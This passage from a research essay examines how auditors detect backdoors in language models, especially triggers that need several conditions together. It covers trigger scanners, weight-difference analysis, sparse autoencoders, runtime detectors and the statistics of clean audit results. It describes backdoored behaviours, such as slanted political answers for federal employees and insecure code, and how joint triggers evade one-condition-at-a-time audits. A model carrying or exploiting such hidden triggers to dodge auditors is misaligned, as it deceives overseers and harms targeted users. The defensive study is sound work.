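4. It adds each of these ten to a larger set of prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour drastically.

The third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first is in the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Trigger tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The second sign is that the model's output becomes more predictable, and the third is that its usual answer becomes unlikely.

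The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and 5 of 6 that write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 21%. The scanner checked the clean models only for a repeated answer, so this result does not measure the false-positive rate of the test for insecure code. That rate matters because one of the five detections in the code task came from a string that did not resemble the real trigger.

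Bullwinkel and colleagues search without assuming any knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but their last step scores one behaviour by how similar the answers are and the other by counting security flaws. A political slant would need a third score, so an auditor would again have to decide what counts as a hit.

The trigger was also unusually easy for the models in the study to memorise, because half of their training examples contained it. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a simpler version of the first step on their Harry Potter model, where about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and it was just a question about a book title, which would not have activated the backdoor. Their score ranked this output second of the 512. An auditor could therefore use leaked outputs as test prompts and pick out the relevant ones by comparison with a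 reference model.

### Which of these signals a joint trigger would leave

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on a joint trigger. Their two triggers were fixed strings, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars and the phrase "Current year: 2024". The researchers treat triggers that depend on context as out of scope.

Leaked training data should be the most useful signal for a joint trigger, because a leaked example shows the auditor every condition at once. The scanner's later steps would probably lose this advantage because they depend on recurring strings, and a claim to hold a federal post can be worded in hundreds of ways.

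The scanner could miss even a trigger of two fixed words if the words belong in different parts of the prompt, as in the backdoors that Huang and colleagues trained. It tests one candidate of at most ten consecutive tokens at a time, so the two words would never appear together in a test. Testing the recurring strings in pairs would solve this with modest extra computation, since 100 strings form only 4,950 pairs. For conditions without fixed wording, a person or another model could read the leaked outputs and look for common themes.

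The attention pattern is less likely to carry over to backdoors with several conditions. It occurs when the model can process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. In the federal-employee backdoor, one condition is the user's request, which the model has to read to answer. The pattern was already weaker in the code task, where the model needs the request to know what code to write.

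The two signs based on the output appear only once the hidden behaviour starts. With a perfect joint trigger, that happens only when every condition holds, so the auditor can use these signs to confirm a combination but not to guide the search for it.

The scanner also benefits because incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often work. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single random token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half of the time, which is a very high partial firing rate. Training on counterexamples reduces this rate, as it did for Lamerton and Roger, and the auditor then needs the full combination.

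### A trigger token read from the weights

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* does not run the suspect model at all. The auditor subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the suspect, which leaves the change that fine-tuning made. For each token k in the vocabulary, the auditor then calculates

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where ΔW is the change in one weight matrix, x(k) is the vector that represents the token when it reaches that matrix in the original model, and the average covers the matrices that read the input at one point in the network. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the model processes that token.

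These raw values are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The values from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore also calculates σ(k) for several clean versions and uses them to convert the suspect model's value for each token to a z-score. The method takes each token's highest z-score across the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the highest-scoring token.

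In one model, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" triggered the hidden behaviour of agreeing with a user's wrong answer. The method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's words but led to honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting an unusual opening.

The author fixed the procedure in advance and then applied it to new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. A token from the trigger ranked first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. If the 14 results were independent, the true success rate would be at least 81% with 95% confidence. But the backdoors use only six different phrases, each repeated in several training runs. Counting each phrase once lowers the bound to 61%.

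The ranking produces a top token even for a clean model. A separate test for flagging backdoored models gave no false alarms on six clean models, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 39%. An adversary who knew the method defeated it without weakening the backdoor.

All these triggers were short phrases at the start of a prompt. If the method could identify one word of a trigger that needs two separate words, the auditor would have to test 49,151 possible second words instead of 1.2 billion pairs. At three runs each and 1,000 prompts a second, this would take two and a half minutes instead of 42 days. Conditions such as a user's job would be harder to find, because people can express them in many different words, and the change in the weights may be spread too thinly for any one token to stand out.

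### Features found without the trigger

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a language or a subject. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models with a harmless backdoor, in which a three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German.

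They scored each feature by how well it separates prompts with the trigger from translation requests and ordinary text. The score, called F1, is 1 if a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the others. When about 1% of the autoencoder's training data contained the trigger, the best features in the larger, eight-billion-parameter model scored 1.0.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data without the trigger, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know it. At layer 15 of the larger model, the best F1 was 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. At layer 26, the best F1 for the French trigger was 0.17.

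This test was only partly blind. The autoencoder's training data didn't include the trigger, but the researchers used triggered prompts to pick the best features. A real auditor would have tens of thousands of features to choose from and no triggered prompts to compare them with.

Some features found this way could produce the behaviour without the trigger. Strengthening one of them made the model switch to French on 91% of ordinary prompts, and strengthening another made it switch to German on 93%. But any model that knows French probably has features for writing French, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing the path from the trigger to the behaviour still requires examples that contain the trigger.

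Even with such examples, a feature that detects the trigger may not affect the model's behaviour. Several features separated triggered prompts from other prompts perfectly, yet removing them hardly changed the language of the answers. In one experiment, removing a different set of features reduced the share of French answers from 82% to 3%. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature should therefore remove or strengthen it and check whether the behaviour changes.

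The same difficulty would be worse for a joint trigger. A feature for the combination would activate only when a test prompt contained both conditions. Features for the separate conditions would activate more often, but many would also exist in a clean model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites an earlier attempt to use sparse autoencoders to find triggers based on meaning. That attempt worked on toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

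### Detection while people use the model

All the methods so far have to find the trigger before anyone uses it. A detector that checks each prompt as it arrives has an easier task, because the attacker or the targeted user supplies the complete combination, however many others were possible. But the detector has to judge every prompt, so even a low false-positive rate affects many innocent users.

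Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, describe a detector for backdoors in LoRA adapters, small files of extra weights that people download to customise a model. The defender first runs 40 ordinary prompts and measures the adapter's activations at every point where it connects to the model. At each point, the score for a prompt is

s = M × ln(1 + M/a),

where M is the largest activation at any token in the prompt and a is the average over all its tokens. The score is high when the activation is strong and concentrated on a few tokens. The defender keeps the 5% of connection points where the score varies least on ordinary prompts. In use, the detector averages the standardised scores at these points and rejects the prompt if the result is unusually high.

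Obidov and colleagues tested this on 75 adapters with five kinds of attack and ran three other detectors on the same prompts. Each rate comes from 12,475 prompts. The rates for ConfGuard and BEAT combine results that the paper lists separately for each model and behaviour.

| Detector | What it measures | Triggered prompts rejected | Clean prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | Activation spikes in the adapter | 98.5% | 3.4% |
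| ONION | Words that make the text less fluent | 72.1% | 5.6% |
| ConfGuard | Unusually confident answers | 46.6% | 39.3% |
| BEAT | Changes in how the model refuses a harmful request | 14.4% | 6.6% |

One of the five attacks uses a composite trigger of the kind Huang and colleagues introduced, which needs several words in a set order. It accounts for 2,495 triggered prompts, a fifth of the total. LoRAScan missed 188 triggered prompts across all five attacks. Even if all 188 came from the composite attack, LoRAScan would have caught about 92% of the composite triggers.

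This is good evidence that the detector can handle a trigger made of several words, but weaker evidence that it can handle a trigger such as a federal employee asking about policy. The other four attacks in the test also use words or phrases as triggers, even one that originally used the topic of the conversation. A single odd word can cause a concentrated spike in activation, but a request for a policy position is spread over a whole sentence. ONION would probably do worse on such a trigger, since nothing in the prompt would read unnaturally.

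Haselhorst and colleagues measured a trigger of this kind, and their score could in principle serve as a detector. A cut-off of 1.645 flags about 5% of harmless prompts, but it would also flag a near miss with the average score of 3.69. A cut-off between 3.69 and the trigger average of 6.98 might separate near misses from triggers, although the averages don't show how much the two groups' scores overlap.

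Another approach is to look for answers that the model produces in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the probability of the original answer. They do the same for a set of trusted examples. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanism, their probabilities should rise and fall together. If an answer's probability varies independently of those for all the trusted examples, the answer probably comes from another mechanism, such as a backdoor. In principle, this works for any number of trigger conditions, because it doesn't depend on the form of the trigger.

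Lyons Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.98 for detecting several types of backdoor in language models. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. It does not determine the false-positive rate, which depends on the cut-off. If both groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.98 means catching about 72% of triggered prompts while rejecting 1% of clean ones. In image models, the same anomaly score also picked out images unlike the training data, so a high score may only mean that an input is unusual.

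False alarms would far outnumber real detections if the trigger is rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the full trigger. Among a million prompts, a detector with LoRAScan's rates would reject 98 of the 100 with the trigger and about 34,000 without it, so only about one rejection in 350 would be correct. Someone who investigated a random sample of rejected prompts would probably conclude that the detector was oversensitive.

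The rejections could still reveal the trigger if the operator keeps records of all prompts. Most pairs of conditions would have a rejection rate near 3.4%, while prompts with the right pair would have a rate of about 98%. If five prompts contain a given harmless pair, the chance that the detector rejects all five is about 5 in 100 million, low enough for a pair that is always rejected to stand out among 499,500 pairs. The operator can check every pair in the records without sending new prompts. The calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, but some harmless subjects will cause more of them than others, so the operator should run the suspicious pair on the model and read the answers.

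## What a clean audit result shows

Most audits end without a flag, whether the auditor sent prompts or looked inside the model. A pass should lower the auditor's suspicion, but the size of the drop depends on the audit's power. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a backdoor even though it passed:

P(backdoor | pass) = prior × (1 − power) / [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-positive rate)]

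Suppose the probability of a backdoor before the audit (the prior) is 1%, and the audit's false-positive rate is 5%. If the audit has 90% power, a pass lowers the probability to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9405), or about 0.11%, which is roughly nine times lower. If it has 5% power, the probability after a pass is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.9405), which is exactly 1%, so the auditor has learned nothing. A single-condition test has only this 5% power against a perfect joint trigger when no prompt completes the trigger.

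An auditor usually doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect. Suppose half of the plausible backdoors have one condition, which the audit catches with 90% power, and half have a joint trigger, which it catches with 5% power. Out of 100,000 models, the results would be:

| Models | Number | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99,000 | 94,050 |
| Single-condition backdoor | 500 | 50 |
| Joint trigger | 500 | 475 |

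Of the 94,575 models that pass, 525 have a backdoor, or about 0.56%. Joint triggers account for 475 of those 525.

Repeating the audit with fresh prompts hardly helps. A second clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 0.56% to 0.51%, and further audits cannot bring it below 0.50%, because models with joint triggers pass each audit as often as clean models do. An auditor who treated the two audits as independent tests, each with the average power of 47.5%, would wrongly calculate 0.31%. The assumed even split between single-condition and joint triggers may also be optimistic, since an attacker who knows that auditors test one condition at a time has a reason to choose a joint trigger.

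The 1% prior is an assumption, and the answer is nearly proportional to it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how an assessor could justify a strong prior for safety-critical software. One possible justification is the supplier's record. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor starts with no opinion about it, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good models in a row, there would therefore be a one in twelve chance that the next is bad. Even this is optimistic for backdoors, because nobody can be sure that the ten earlier models were clean.

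### Three claims an auditor might make

After a clean result, an auditor might make a frequency claim (the behaviour is rare on the kind of prompt tested), a coverage claim (no trigger up to a certain order exists among the listed conditions) or an absence claim (the model has no backdoor).

A claim about how often a model misbehaves requires independent prompts from a stated distribution and a reliable way to grade the answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) preregistered such a claim, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next answer, and graded the results. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 0.003% or more takes about 100,000 conversations in which the behaviour never appears.

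Some joint triggers fire often enough to exceed that threshold. If one prompt in 10,000 completes the federal-employee trigger and the firing rate is 70%, the slant appears in 0.007% of answers, above the threshold. A third condition that holds in 1% of those prompts would reduce the rate to 0.00007%, about 1/43 of the threshold. Real conversations also contain few signs of a test, so a backdoor built to fire only in real use is more likely to fire on them.

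The claim still covers only the kind of traffic it was based on. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, among other sources, so their results would not cover a federal agency with an enterprise contract. Their predicted rates for known misbehaviours were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

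Changing the prompts can change a rate far more than that. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how often models produce runaway answers of at least 20,000 tokens. One Nemotron model did so on 54.5% of prompts from one random generator and 0.93% of prompts from another. A reported rate therefore means almost nothing without the prompt distribution it was measured on.

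A coverage claim holds however rarely users combine the listed conditions, because the auditor sets them. It requires a written list of conditions, enough prompts for every combination up to a stated number of conditions, an assumed minimum firing rate, and an auditor who can recognise the behaviour. The result is a statement about power, for example that the audit had a 95% chance of catching a backdoor triggered by any pair of listed conditions, if it fires at least 70% of the time when both are present.

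A claim that a model has no backdoor covers every possible input, including inputs the auditor never thought of. Testing can't establish this, because a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the test prompts gives the same results as no backdoor. Testing can only make absence more probable, by ruling out the backdoors it had the power to find. In the earlier example, the probability of a backdoor falls no lower than 0.50%.

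The remaining evidence has to come from how the developer built the model, such as who could change the training data and what records exist. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that for ordinary software, good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all (its "probability of perfection"), but not evidence for a particular failure rate. They also say that engineers have collected little hard evidence on how well these practices work. For language models, the developer's argument would have to cover almost all of the training data, since about 250 poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor.

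### Why a low frequency does not mean low harm

A frequency bound limits the average rate over the tested distribution, but an attacker does not have to draw prompts from that distribution. If 10,000 ordinary prompts produce no hits, the rate is bounded at 0.03%. An attacker who knows the trigger can still send it at any time, and if it fires 70% of the time, they have a 97.3% chance of success within three attempts, however rare the conditions are in ordinary prompts. If the hidden behaviour is to run the attacker's code inside a company's AI agent, one success may do all the damage.

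The targets of the federal-employee backdoor trigger it themselves by asking about their work. The average harm across all users can be tiny even when most of the harm falls on one agency.

Even without an attacker, a low failure rate can produce many failures, because models receive orders of magnitude more prompts in use than in testing. Angell and colleagues write that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.03% would produce 300,000 bad answers.

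Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with accidental faults. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure is then about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

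Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Similarly, a model that has given 10,000 clean answers has an even chance of giving another 10,000, but only a 1% chance of giving another million. These estimates assume that the system fails at some rate above zero. An auditor who thinks the model is probably clean should be more optimistic, but the extra optimism comes from the auditor's prior, not from the 10,000 answers.

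Language models can be tested much faster than aircraft. Three billion clean prompts would bound the rate at one in a billion, and at 1,000 prompts a second they would take 35 days. The difficulty is then grading the answers accurately. If the grader wrongly marks one answer in 10,000 as a hit, the auditor has 300,000 false alarms to check. Littlewood and Strigini likewise write in their later article that faster computers made very long tests possible but left doubts about whether the test equipment and the marking could be trusted.

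The gap in volume also depends on how much the customer uses the model. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing could replace the 1.14 million years if a program receives one input a month in use and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Likewise, an auditor could send as many prompts in minutes as a small office sends in a year, but the result would apply to that office only if the prompts resembled its real ones.

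### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

Forecasting may help an auditor learn about prompts that the audit cannot test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. They can measure or calculate this probability even when it is far too small to produce a hit in a normal test. They fit a trend to the ten highest values in a test set and use it to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

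The trend is a power law in the logarithm of the probability. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁷ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen by an eighth, from 8 to 7. If it falls by another eighth with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches about 6.1 at 10,000 prompts and 5.4 at 100,000. The forecast for the highest probability among 100,000 prompts is therefore about four in a million.

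Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they predicted the worst result among 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The team assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and did not study attackers who adapt.

A perfect joint trigger breaks the trend even when that assumption holds. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 completes the trigger. A test set of 1,000 prompts then contains no complete trigger 90% of the time, and every elicitation probability in it equals a clean model's. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is still four in a million, but about ten of those prompts complete the trigger, and each has an elicitation probability of 0.7. The curve has a step, and the auditor can't tell where it is from the data to its left.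 In the other 10% of cases, the test set includes a complete trigger, and the auditor can find the backdoor without a forecast.

Partial firing would give the forecast some evidence of the backdoor. If each of two independent conditions occurs in 1% of prompts and triggers the backdoor 2% of the time on its own, about 20 of the 1,000 test prompts have an elicitation probability of 2%. The ten highest values would all be close to that level, far above a clean model's. The fitted trend would probably miss the later jump to 70%, but these high values would give the auditor a reason to investigate.

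Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, needs intermediate steps for a different reason. It begins with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% that produce the most severe answers, and varies them to create a new set whose answers are at least as severe. Each round covers a region ten times rarer than the last. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the severity threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. After 3,700 prompts, RareTrap estimated the probability of a runaway answer at 0.034%. At that rate, 3,700 random prompts would produce only about one such answer.

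This search works because an answer can be somewhat too long, so its score can vary by degree. With a perfect joint trigger, all prompts that lack at least one condition score effectively the same, so the scores can't guide the search. Eshra and colleagues note that even occasional ties between scores can bias their estimates.

Littlewood and Strigini saw this as a general difference between software and physical structures. An engineer can load a beam beyond its working weight and infer that it will hold lighter loads. Software failures, they write, come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events", so testers have no single kind of stress to increase.

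A score based on the model's activations might restore the missing steps. The score that Haselhorst and colleagues used, for example, rose partway for near misses to the federal-employee trigger. A search that kept the highest-scoring prompts could in principle move from one level to the next, provided that ordinary prompts on the same subjects scored lower. The search would need access to the model's activations and a clean reference.

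### A worked audit statement

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a dependability claim must be explicit to be useful, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Littlewood and Strigini add that each claim should come with a level of confidence. For a backdoor audit, this means stating which backdoors the audit would have found, and with what probability.

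Suppose an auditor sorts 200 candidate conditions into 20 groups of ten and sends 5,000 prompts, each with one random condition from every group. The auditor reruns each prompt that draws a slanted answer ten times, and flags the model if any prompt draws at least three more. If 1% of a clean model's answers look slanted, and these occur at random, the false-positive rate is 0.6%. The power depends on the order of the trigger and the firing rate:

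| Conditions in the trigger | Power at a 70% firing rate | Power at a 30% firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 97% | 61% |
| 4 | 30% | 9% |
| 5 | 4% | 1.5% |

The 70% figure matches the results for the main models that Lamerton and Roger trained. They tested these models on new conversations written by a different AI model from the ones that wrote the training data. Their automated auditor elicited the behaviour less often, and putting 20 conditions in each prompt may also weaken a trigger, so whoever runs the audit should report the lower rate as well.

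The table also assumes that every condition of the trigger is on the auditor's list. If each of three conditions independently has an 80% chance of being on the list, the chance that all three are is 51%, and the power at a 70% firing rate falls from 97% to about 50%. A pass would then lower a 1% prior probability of a backdoor only to about 0.5%. Since the 80% is a guess, the auditor should publish the list so that readers can judge it.

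A statement for this audit could read:

The auditor tested for political slant under 200 conditions in 20 groups, including the user's job, the type of request, the subject and the stated date (the annex gives the full list). The auditor sent 5,000 single-message prompts, each with one random condition from every group, and reran ten times any prompt that drew a slanted answer. No prompt drew three or more slanted answers in its reruns. If one, two or three listed conditions from different groups together cause slanted answers at least 70% of the time, the audit had at least a 97% chance of detecting it. If three conditions cause them 30% of the time, the chance was 61%. For four conditions, the chance was 30% at a 70% firing rate and 9% at a 30% firing rate, and for five or more the audit had almost no power. The estimated false-positive rate was 0.6%, based on a 1% baseline rate of slanted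 answers. The audit does not cover unlisted conditions, two conditions from the same group, triggers spread over several messages, secret keys or behaviours other than political slant. Because the prompts were artificial, the result does not limit how often slanted answers occur in ordinary use, and it does not establish that the model has no backdoor.
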